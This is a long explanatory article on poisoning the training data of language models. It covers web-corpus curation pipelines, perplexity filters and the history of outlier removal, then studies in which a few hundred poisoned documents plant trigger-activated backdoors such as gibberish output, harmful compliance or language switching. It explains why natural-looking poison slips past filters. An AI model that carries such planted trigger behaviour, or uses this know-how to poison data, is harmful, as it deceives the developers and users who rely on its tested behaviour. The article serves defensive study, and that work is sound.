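# Why filters miss natural-looking poison in language-model training data, and what older work on outlier removal teaches

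## What is data poisoning, and how is web text filtered before training?

Data poisoning is the practice of adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known case was in 2006 and targeted software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers followed. Large language models are more exposed than any of these systems because their developers take most of the training text from the open web.

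A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a passage, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. Over trillions of adjustments, the model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument from this same signal. The pages are not labelled true or false, so a page that praises a certain medicine makes the model slightly more likely to continue similar sentences with similar praise, whether or not the medicine works. This first stage, on a huge general corpus, is called pretraining. Post-training, on a much smaller set of chosen data, then turns the model into a usable assistant.

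Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots running since 2007. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) combined 96 such snapshots into a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, more than any team could read. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that outsiders can tamper with such data in practice.

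### Three kinds of damage

Some poison makes the model worse overall. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it aims to leave people without a working system. An early example ruined a spam filter by teaching it to block legitimate mail. Such broad damage is usually easy to notice because accuracy falls on ordinary tests, which leads the developer to look for the cause.

A backdoor, which is harder to notice, is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In the first demonstration on neural networks, in 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled those images. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the new label but still classified other images correctly. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and the planted behaviour might be nonsense, insecure code or an answer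 the model would otherwise refuse to give. A developer who tests the model without the trigger sees nothing wrong. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) list this normal behaviour on clean inputs, which they call clean performance, among the standard measures of an attack's success.

Poison can also change what a model asserts without any trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, consider an attacker who tries to reach the model's users by making it repeat certain claims or recommendations. To measure such a shift, they took sentences favouring one of two rival companies, swapped the names, and checked which version the model assigned the higher probability. Because there is no trigger, everyone who asks about the subject gets the slanted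 answer, but the slant may be mild, and a general test of mathematics or reading comprehension is unlikely to detect it.

The literature often calls poison "stealthy", but Fendley and colleagues found that some authors mean it is hard to detect and others mean it makes up a small fraction of the data. This fraction is called the contamination rate, written ε. A filter that works before training can use only the documents themselves, not the model's later behaviour or the attacker's purpose.

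### One page through the pipeline

A curation pipeline is the sequence of checks that turns crawled pages into a training corpus. Most pipelines use the same five checks, though developers order them differently. Suppose a hobbyist publishes a page on removing limescale from a kettle, and a crawler saves a copy.

The crawler saves HTML, the code behind the page, so the first step is to extract the advice about limescale and discard the menu, the cookie notice and the footer. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version of its pages, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text in it. When they trained otherwise identical small models on that version and on text they had extracted themselves, the models trained on their own extraction scored clearly higher. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), open-source extraction tools also often corrupt or drop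 mathematics and code, so the AI company Reflection wrote its own tool for its Beam model.

Next, a small classifier estimates the language of each page, and a developer who wants English drops pages with low English scores. When Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied only a standard English filter to a sample of Common Crawl, 28.2% of the data remained.

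The next filters are simple rules based on counts. They reject pages that are very short or very long, consist largely of symbols, keep repeating the same lines, or lack common words such as "the", "of" and "and", which nearly all English prose contains. These rules are meant to remove spam, keyword lists and other junk. The kettle page passes, though most pages do not. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that these rules, the language check and a blocklist of spam and adult sites together cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

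It is worth seeing how developers choose such rules, since the method shows what they are for. Penedo and colleagues computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse body of web text and looked for places where the two differed. That gave 16 candidate rules. They trained small models on the output of each and kept the three that raised test scores most. The Reflection team put a number on the same idea. A language model with written instructions scored a sample of documents for quality from 0 to 4, and the team then rated each candidate filter F by its efficiency:

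e(F) = (mean quality of what F keeps − mean quality before F) / share of tokens F removes

Removing documents at random has an expected efficiency of zero. A good filter raises average quality a lot while removing little text. The formula doesn't account for attackers, so removing every poisoned page in the sample would not raise a filter's efficiency unless those pages also scored badly for quality.

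Duplicate removal is the fourth stage. The web contains many mirrors, reprints and repeated crawls of the same site, and training on many copies wastes computation and encourages the model to memorise. Exact copies are easy to find because identical texts produce the same hash, a short code computed from the text. To find near-copies, such as one article under different headers, developers mostly use MinHash, which reduces each document's overlapping word sequences to a fingerprint. Similar documents tend to have fingerprints that partly match. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, exact matching reduced the corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and the search for near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A third pass removed repeated passages inside the remaining documents.

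Rare text is not necessarily good text, though. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their snapshots at once, only a tenth of a 2013 crawl remained, and that tenth was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists.

The last stage is the learned quality classifier, and developers define quality differently. The Olmo 3 developers trained theirs to give high scores to pages that resemble collections of explanations and assistant conversations more than ordinary web text. Penedo and colleagues had a large language model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, pitched at school level, and trained a small model to imitate the scores. Keeping pages that scored 3 or more reduced their 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The Reflection team tested this classifier and another popular one on pages whose quality the team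 considered unambiguous. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two scored 0.52 and 0.65, and the team trained its own.

A page with a high quality score can be repeated in training as well as kept. Reflection sorted its English web text into twenty tiers of quality, kept the top nine, and repeated the best of it up to about twice in training. The model would then train on a well-written kettle page more than once, whether or not its content was sound.

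None of these stages was built to find an adversary. The Reflection team did assemble a small "adversarial" test for its quality classifier, but "adversarial" there means awkward cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that the filtering relies on the assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content. This is reasonable for ordinary web pages, since people who write gibberish seldom have good information to offer. But an attacker has good reason to put harmful content in well-written text, and Graf and colleagues estimate that some planted text survives every stage.

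A defender also cannot count on developers to keep their current filters. Mohri and colleagues trained models of increasing size on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The larger models, given enough training, did best on the unfiltered text. The researchers acknowledge that someone could construct harmful data, such as false content that looks just like good data, but say they do not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. They measured average performance on a crawl that nobody had deliberately poisoned for the experiment, so their result gives developers a reason to loosen filters but does not show that doing so would be safe.

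### Perplexity

Some pipelines use a further measure of quality, and it matters here because it comes closest to a direct measure of how normal a text looks. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

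In this example, the text is "The kettle is boiling", each word counts as one token, and the probabilities are invented. The model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the opening word, "kettle" 0.02 after "The", "is" 0.4 after "The kettle", and "boiling" 0.2 after "The kettle is". The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −2.30, −3.91, −0.92 and −1.61, and their average is −2.185. The perplexity is exp(2.185), or about 8.9. Loosely speaking, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among nine equally likely words.

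If "boiling" is replaced with "parliament", which has a probability of 0.0001, one logarithm changes from −1.61 to −9.21 and the perplexity rises to about 59. Random characters would raise it far more. A false but ordinary sentence, such as a claim that kettles never need descaling, may not raise it at all, because perplexity measures how probable the words are, not whether the claim is true.

A perplexity filter uses a document's perplexity to decide whether to keep it. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which a developer trains a small reference model, scores every document with it, and discards those whose perplexity is farthest from the median in either direction. Very high perplexity suggests garbled text, and very low perplexity often comes from repetitive text. Penedo and colleagues describe an older pipeline that kept only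 text with low perplexity under a simple model trained on Wikipedia. Both methods keep documents that resemble other text, which is the corpus itself in the first case and an encyclopaedia in the second.

### What a filter would have to achieve

Two rates measure how well a filter separates poisoned documents from clean ones. Recall is the share of poisoned documents it removes, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it removes by mistake. Both are needed, because a filter that deletes everything has perfect recall but also removes every clean document.

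Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 100 poisoned ones, so that ε is 0.01%. A filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% removes 90 poisoned documents and 9,999 clean ones. That would be an excellent result, even though more than 99% of the removed documents are clean and ten poisoned ones remain.

Curation pipelines look very different by these measures. In the English part of Beam's web data, 100.8 trillion tokens shrank to 47.0 trillion after the removal of near-copies, 14.9 trillion after the counting rules and 6.7 trillion after the quality classifier. One might think that a process this severe must take most of the poison with it. But severity is only a high false-positive rate, and it helps against poison only if recall is higher still. With R for recall and F for the false-positive rate, the contamination rate after filtering is

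ε′ = ε(1 − R) / [ ε(1 − R) + (1 − ε)(1 − F) ]

If R equals F, ε′ equals ε, so the corpus shrinks but its contamination rate stays the same. If R is below F, the contamination rate rises. Suppose the filter removes 80% of the clean documents in the corpus of one million but only half of the poisoned ones, because the poison reads better than the average web page. Then 50 poisoned documents remain among about 200,000, and the contamination rate has risen from 0.01% to 0.025%, even though the number of poisoned documents has halved. Whether the effect on the model depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share is an empirical question, and an important one for language models.

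The defence therefore depends on recall, which in turn depends on whether poison looks different from the rest of the data. Defenders have long assumed that it does. NIST says data sanitisation, the removal of suspect examples before training, relies on poisoned samples typically differing from regular ones, but it also warns that finding poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". Outlier removal, the simplest form of sanitisation, discards the points that lie far from the others. Inlier-mimicking poison can evade it by scoring as normal on whatever measure the filter uses.

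## Why did removing outliers fail against poison that looks normal?

Outlier removal needs a definition of normal, which defenders usually get by computing an average or some richer summary of the data they have collected. Any poison in that data contributes to the definition too. Security researchers encountered this problem in network monitoring years before anyone trained a large language model on the web.

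### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

A denial-of-service attack tries to overwhelm a target with a flood of traffic. The flood crosses an internet provider's network over several links, mixed with ordinary traffic, so it may not stand out on any one link. To catch such attacks in transit, one detector from the 2000s watched all the links together using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few directions in which measurements vary most, such as a daily rise and fall that many links share. On Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes, four directions accounted for most of the variation. For each new five-minute measurement, the detector subtracted the part that lay along those directions and raised an alarm if the remainder was large.

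*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied what happens when an attacker adds spurious traffic while such a detector is learning. Because PCA looks for variation, added traffic that fluctuates along one route makes later fluctuation on that route look ordinary. The team trained the detector on one week of Abilene data and simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute interval of the next week. The detector missed 3.67% of the floods after training on clean data. When the added traffic raised the average load on the links by 10%, it missed 28% if the attacker could observe only one link and 38% if the attacker could observe the whole network. At a 20% increase, the detector was little better than guessing.

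Traffic patterns drift, so a provider has to retrain such a detector regularly, typically every week. Before retraining, the provider removes the measurements that the current detector flagged. Slow poisoning evaded this form of outlier removal. In a simulation of many weeks, Rubinstein and colleagues let the poisoned load grow by 5% a week. After three weeks, the detector missed half of the floods. Reaching that rate in a single week would have taken an increase of about 18%. The detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic, because earlier poison had already shifted the standard it used to judge each week's poison.

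Their defence, also named Antidote, replaced the variance used in PCA with the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. Variance squares every deviation, so a few huge values can dominate it. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median absolute deviation is 1. If the 5 becomes 500, it is still 1, whereas the variance rises from 2 to almost 40,000. Statisticians call a method a robust estimator if its answer stays near the truth when someone corrupts a limited share of the data.

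Antidote did nearly as well as the original detector on clean traffic, and attackers evaded it about half as often at any given level of poison. When the poisoned load grew by 2% a week, they evaded Antidote less than 20% of the time after ten weeks, compared with more than 50% for the original. When the load grew faster, the evasion rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the added traffic became large enough for the detector to detect and discard.

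Antidote halved the missed floods but still missed many, and the comparison is somewhat biased in its favor because the attackers had tuned their traffic to PCA. The scheme that worked best against PCA worked worst against Antidote, and the team did not know how well an attack designed for Antidote would work.

### Limits on how far poison can move the centre

Experiments can only test attacks that someone has thought of. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out what the best possible attack could achieve against a simpler detector. This detector averages its training points to get a centre and accepts any new point within a fixed distance r of it. Only accepted points join the training data, and each one moves the centre a little. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a distant point must therefore drag the centre towards it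 using points that the detector accepts. Each of these must lie within r of the current centre, which limits how far it can move the centre.

Kloft and Laskov measure the resulting shift, D, in multiples of r. In the table, the detector starts with n = 1,000 clean points, and i is the number of poisoned points.

| Detector's memory | Attacker's share of new data | Largest shift D | Poison needed for D = 3 |
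|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | All | ln(1 + i/n) | About 19,100 points |
| Keeps the number of points fixed | All | i/n | 3,000 points |
| Keeps the number of points fixed | A share ν | ν/(1 − ν), on average | At least 75% of new data |

A detector that keeps all its training data is hard for an attacker to shift because each new point counts for less than the one before. But it is just as slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic, which were the reason for retraining it. If the detector discards old data, the number of poisoned points the attacker needs grows only in proportion to the shift, rather than exponentially. Kloft and Laskov also tried a more careful method, deleting the stored point most similar to each new one to keep the data varied, but the shift still grew in proportion to the number of poisoned points.

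The detector's real protection is a steady supply of clean data. Each poisoned point pulls the centre outwards in proportion to its distance from the centre, which is at most one radius. Each clean point pulls the centre back, on average, in proportion to D, the distance it has already moved, measured in radii. If a share ν of the new points is poison, the two pulls balance when ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, so D = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can therefore move the centre at most 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. In a simulation of half a million updates, the centre stayed close to the predicted path.

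The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all clean points. In practice, once its centre has shifted, the detector may reject some clean points on the far side that would otherwise help pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore considered an operator who restores a safe copy of the detector whenever it rejects more than a fraction α of the clean points. With α at 1%, the limit for an attacker with 5% of the data rises only to 0.063 radii.

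A defender can contain slow poisoning by starting from clean data, keeping the attacker's share small and monitoring false positives. The drift will then be a small fraction of the radius, but that could still be harmful if the radius has to be large.

### One dimension and ten thousand

A textbook example shows the difference between catching poison and limiting its damage. In a set of 1,000 numbers, 970 are clean and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 30 are poison, so ε is 3%. A defender wants to estimate the mean of the clean numbers, so they discard everything more than 3 away from the median. The median is a safe reference point because 30 extra numbers on one side move it by only about 0.04.

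If every poisoned number is 100, together they would move the mean by 30 × 100 / 1,000 = 3.0, but the filter removes them all, so they do no damage. If every poisoned number is 2.5, the filter keeps them all, and they move the mean by 30 × 2.5 / 1,000 = 0.075. Recall has fallen from 100% to zero, but the filter still limits the damage. In one dimension, poison must stay within about 3 of the centre to escape removal, and there it can move the mean by at most about 0.09.

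If each point has d coordinates instead of one, and every coordinate of a clean point has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then a clean point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of d squares that average 1 each. Its distance is therefore about √d. With d = 10,000 that is 100, and nearly all clean points lie between 98 and 102. A filter that removed every point more than 3 from the centre would delete the whole dataset, so the defender has to set the cutoff somewhere above 100.

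A poisoned point with the value 100 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others now passes the filter, because its distance from the centre is typical. If 3% of the points are like this, they move the mean by 0.03 × 100 = 3.0, the same shift that the one-dimensional filter prevented. In general, poison that passes a distance filter can shift the mean by about ε√d.

Checking each coordinate separately would catch this poison, but it would miss points with the value 1 in every coordinate. Those points also lie at distance 100, and none of their coordinates looks unusual. Poison of this kind moves the mean by only 0.03 in each coordinate, but over 10,000 coordinates those shifts again combine into a distance of 3.0.

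The limit that Kloft and Laskov proved has the same weakness, because it is a fraction of the detector's radius. To accept clean points in 10,000 dimensions, their detector would need a radius of about 100 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.053 radii would be 5.3 standard deviations. Their web-request data had far more dimensions, because they described each request by the three-byte sequences in it, and there are 256³, or nearly 17 million, possible sequences. The coordinates of real data are seldom independent, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

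### Estimators that look for excess variance

Statisticians had long known of estimators that avoid the factor √d, but computing them took time that grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found a fast method in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). It works because poison can move the mean far only if the poisoned points are shifted in a common direction. Even if each point looks normal by itself, together they make the variance in that direction too large.

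In the example with 10,000 dimensions, clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction. Along the poisoned coordinate, the variance of the whole dataset is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 100² − 3², or about 292. Poison with the value 1 in every coordinate produces the same variance along the diagonal. The method finds the direction with the greatest variance. If that variance is no larger than clean data could produce, the method stops and reports the mean of the remaining points. Otherwise it discards the points farthest out in that direction and starts again.

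The limit on how far poison can shift the mean does not depend on the number of dimensions, d. To move the mean by δ, a share ε of the points must lie about δ/ε from it in some direction, which adds roughly ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. If the filter allows an excess variance of at most v, then δ can be at most about √(εv).

How strict the filter can be depends on what the defender knows about the clean data. A defender who knows only an upper limit on its variance has an error of order √ε, or about 0.17 standard deviations for 3% poison, ignoring constant factors. If the clean data follows a bell curve of known variance, the error is of order ε√ln(1/ε), or about 0.06, and both errors are far smaller than 3.0.

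However, some error proportional to ε is unavoidable, because the defender does not know which points are poison. Suppose the clean data follows one of two bell curves, centred at 0 and 0.077, but the defender does not know which. The curves overlap by about 97%. An attacker who controls 3% of the data can add poison wherever the true curve is lower than the other, so that both cases produce exactly the same mixture. Any estimate must then be wrong by at least 0.039 in one of the two cases, however much data the defender collects. The median in the one-dimensional example moved by this same 0.039, so no method can do better than the median in one dimension.

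These guarantees also require many examples and a reliable estimate of how much variance is normal. The number of examples needed grows roughly as d/ε², which is about 11 million for 10,000 dimensions and 3% poison. In real text, a cluster of legitimate pages on a rare subject also creates excess variance, and a filter that uses only variance can't distinguish it from a cluster of poison.

In *Sever* (2019), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues extended the idea from averages to trained models. They computed the gradient for each training example, which describes how that example alone would change the model's parameters, and then looked for directions in which the gradients varied unusually widely. On a spam dataset with 1% poison, the error was 7.4% with Sever and between 13.4% and 20.5% with the other defences they tried, compared with 3% without poison. Other researchers have since applied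 such spectral filters to language-model data.

### Poison built to pass the filter

Most defenders in those years used simpler tools than Sever. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) attacked five of them. The first removed points far from the average of their class. The second measured the same distance, but only along the line joining the averages of the two classes. The third trained a model on all the data and removed the points it fitted worst. The fourth removed points far from their nearest neighbours. The fifth removed points that did not fit the main directions of variation in the data, much as the network detector did.

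In each experiment, the poison amounted to 3% of the clean data, and each defence discarded the 5% of each class that it scored as most anomalous. The defender could therefore have removed every poisoned point. The model was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. For the two text datasets, its input was a list of word counts for each email or film review.

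| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam or legitimate email) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (favourable or unfavourable review) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs or fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | About 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1 or 7) | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

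The figures with poisoning are for whichever of the five defences did best. On Enron, adding about 124 poisoned emails made the spam filter misclassify nearly one in four emails.

A filter removes points according to a rule, and an attacker who knows the rule can search the points it allows for those that do the most damage. The defender can tighten the rule only so far, because it must still allow nearly all of the clean data. Koh and colleagues add that anomaly detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, such as faulty measurements, whereas an attacker can coordinate poisoned points. A detector that looks for isolated points misses a poisoned point that has other poisoned points around it.

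They also found that stronger regularisation generally increased the error when the defender removed points far from their class average. Regularisation is a common precaution, and it seems a natural defence because it limits how strongly a model can respond to any one example. The researchers' explanation is that the model became less able to fit the poison and the clean data at the same time, so it fitted the clean data worse.

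Damage was greatest on the two text datasets, which have more features than examples. The handwritten digits have far fewer features than examples, and the two classes are easy to separate. In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang showed that no attack could do much damage on the digits at low contamination rates if the defender used the two filters based on class averages. They suspected that the number of features and the separation between classes explain much of the difference between datasets, which agrees with the ε√d calculation.

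One fair objection is that Koh and colleagues assumed a well-informed attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They argue that security should not depend on keeping these secret, and they also tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the procedure. Changing the training algorithm or the measure of error did little to help four of the defences, but it made the defence that removes badly fitted points much more effective. The poison also consisted only of word counts, which need not correspond to any readable sentence. A person reading it might have noticed at once, but nobody can read a whole web-sized dataset.

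Koh and colleagues also found evidence in favour of outlier removal. They tried existing attacks from the literature against the same five defences, and none got past them. One method from 2017, even after they had improved it for word counts, reached an error of only 10.0% on Enron when the defender removed badly fitted points. They note that an attacker can change the model arbitrarily if there is no limit on distance. Dropping two of the five filters, the nearest-neighbour filter and the one based on main directions, would not have changed the results.

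Outlier removal stops attackers who ignore it and makes the others work harder. But its success against old attacks is not evidence about new ones. The old attacks failed because their designers had not considered the filter, and an attacker who does consider it faces a different and easier problem than the tests suggest.

### Average error and rare inputs

All of these results concern averages. Kloft and Laskov limit how far a mean can move, Diakonikolas and colleagues limit the error in estimating one, and Koh and colleagues count mistakes over a whole test set. Averages are a suitable measure when an attacker wants to make a spam filter useless for everyone. A backdoor attack has a much narrower aim because the model has to fail only when the trigger is present.

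If a trigger appears in one input in a million and the model fails on every such input, the average error rises by only one millionth. A guarantee that poison can raise the average error by no more than one percentage point would still hold for this model. It would also hold for a model that fails on every member of a group making up 1% of the inputs. Lowering the average error would not solve this problem, because these failures barely affect the average.

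Narrow attacks are also easier. Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker has to change the model substantially to change a good fraction of all predictions, but not to hit a single target. They cite earlier work on images in which about 50 poisoned training examples could cause an error on one chosen test image. They add that designers of backdoors in image classifiers had succeeded without knowing which model the defender used, so the objection about the attacker's knowledge is weaker here.

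In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), Jagielski and colleagues studied attacks that target a group of similar inputs, rather than the whole population or a single input. The attacker picks a group, such as people of a certain age and occupation in census records, and adds examples that resemble it but have the wrong label. The model then makes mistakes about the group and works almost normally for everyone else. The attack needs no trigger because it makes the model fail on ordinary inputs. It worked on images, text and census records, and existing defences often failed to stop it.

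They also proved that no defence can work if the data fall into k distinct groups, each example has one of two labels, and the learner decides about each group using only that group's training examples. With n examples in total, the smallest group has at most n/k members, so roughly n/k poisoned examples are enough to change the learner's decision about it.

With 10,000 examples in 100 groups, the smallest group has at most 100 members. An attacker can match them by adding 100 examples with the opposite label, or about 1% of the data. The defender then sees a group split evenly between two labels. The data would look the same if the opposite label were correct and the attacker had added the other half. Removing outliers does not help because neither half lies further out than the other.

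The proof's result depends heavily on its assumptions. Real models do carry over what they learn from one group to another, so clean examples from other groups might help correct a poisoned one. But Jagielski and colleagues argue that large neural networks tend to memorise the examples of rare groups, which makes them more like the learner in the proof. A defender may also have information from outside the data. Knowing where each document came from, who could edit it and when it appeared could reveal which of two conflicting sets was added later, and a small trusted sample could show which label is right.

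If the same reasoning extends to a backdoor, the relevant group is the set of inputs that contain the trigger. If an attacker chooses a trigger that never occurs in clean data, every training example in that group is poisoned. The poison then has no correct examples to outnumber, so the counting argument gives no minimum share of the data that an attacker must control.

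## How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

Work on robust estimators measures contamination as a share of the data, and early experiments on poisoned pretraining did the same. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens each. They assumed an attacker had written 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. They then gave the models ordinary post-training on clean data, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

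The team tried to plant four behaviours. Three depended on a trigger: answering with gibberish, repeating a developer's private instructions to the model, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour a chosen product or a false claim. All except compliance with harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The models poisoned to comply with harmful requests were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

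The team also tested the gibberish backdoor with smaller shares of poison. It worked about as well at 0.01% of the training data as at 0.1%, and it clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

However, every model in the study trained on the same amount of text, so 0.001% always meant one million tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the share of poisoned tokens or their number mattered. If the share matters, poisoning a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, would take 150 million tokens, or 150,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. If the number matters, about 1,000 such pages would be enough for a corpus of any larger size.

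### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, held the number of poisoned documents fixed and varied the amount of clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

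That made eight combinations of model and corpus. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained a model on each version three times, with different random seeds, for 72 models in all. The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured it by having each model continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

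With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the usual corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest, so the backdoor still worked when the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

The timing of the effect also suggests that models of different sizes need a similar number of poisoned documents. Because the poison was spread at random, a model halfway through training had seen about half of it. Curves published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, show the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models starting to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest model was slower. With 250 documents its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or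 more for the larger models, but with 500 documents all four sizes finished close together. The number needed is therefore only nearly constant, and in these runs the smallest model needed the most poison. The researchers note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text in their training data.

They also tested a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save computing time, they resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved copy. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. In a further test, they started from copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. All three learned the backdoor from the same small number of poisoned batches, although the last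 had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small chosen dataset, gave a similar result. The team fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples the backdoor needed changed little as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also repeated the language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. At all three dataset sizes, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

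The researchers fitted formulas to these results. For Llama, with n examples in total and β of them poisoned, the formula is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

At a success rate of 80%, β is about 30 for 1,000 examples and about 34 for 100,000. By this formula, an attacker needs about four more poisoned examples when the data grows a hundredfold. The team warns that small changes to the data could produce a different formula, so the slow growth is more reliable than the exact numbers.

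They acknowledge that they did not show the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training. When they simulated post-training for the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, the backdoor almost disappeared. They planted only a few simple behaviours and do not know whether more complex ones need more poison. Anthropic adds that the trend may not hold for larger models. FineWeb has nearly 60 times as many tokens as the largest corpus in the study, so applying the figure of 250 to it is an extrapolation.

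### Why more clean text may not help

A training step mainly changes what the model predicts in similar contexts. Clean text without the trigger doesn't show the model how to respond correctly when the trigger appears. Doubling the clean text therefore doubles the evidence about ordinary topics but adds little that could contradict the backdoor.

In the Llama experiment, the data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions. The clean examples most similar to the poison were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, and the researchers always used as many of these as there were poisoned examples. Adding unrelated clean data therefore did not dilute the poison, but the researchers didn't test whether a large amount of closely related clean data would.

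Related clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found sets of poisoned fine-tuning examples that did not produce a backdoor alone but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that if every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model can connect the behaviour with anything else the examples share. Clean examples without the trigger rule out those alternatives. This limits what a filter can detect by examining one document at a time, because the effect of a poisoned document can depend on the clean ones around it.

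The number needed can be higher than 250. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in models that use software tools, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. It counts a run as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but this is a weaker test than the one on Llama because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

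Training settings also affect how many poisoned examples an attack needs. When Souly and colleagues changed the learning rate, which controls how much each example alters the model, the attack needed between 20 and 90 poisoned examples to reach 80% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer therefore can't treat 250 as a safety limit. In at least one published fine-tuning attack, however, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

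Share also matters when poison makes a model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. For a contamination rate ε, the relative increase in perplexity Δ roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. With a fixed amount of poison, doubling the corpus halves the poisoned fraction ε and so divides the damage by 2^a. Clean text dilutes this kind of poison because a clean document on almost any subject improves the model's average performance.

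The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which was a surprise because the simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. In that theory, a share ε of poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. A well-trained model is at a minimum of its error, where the slope is zero, so a small movement of size ε raises the error by only about ε². Halder and colleagues show in a simplified model that the exponent can differ from a whole number when rare examples carry much of the useful information.

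### Few documents are not necessarily ordinary-looking

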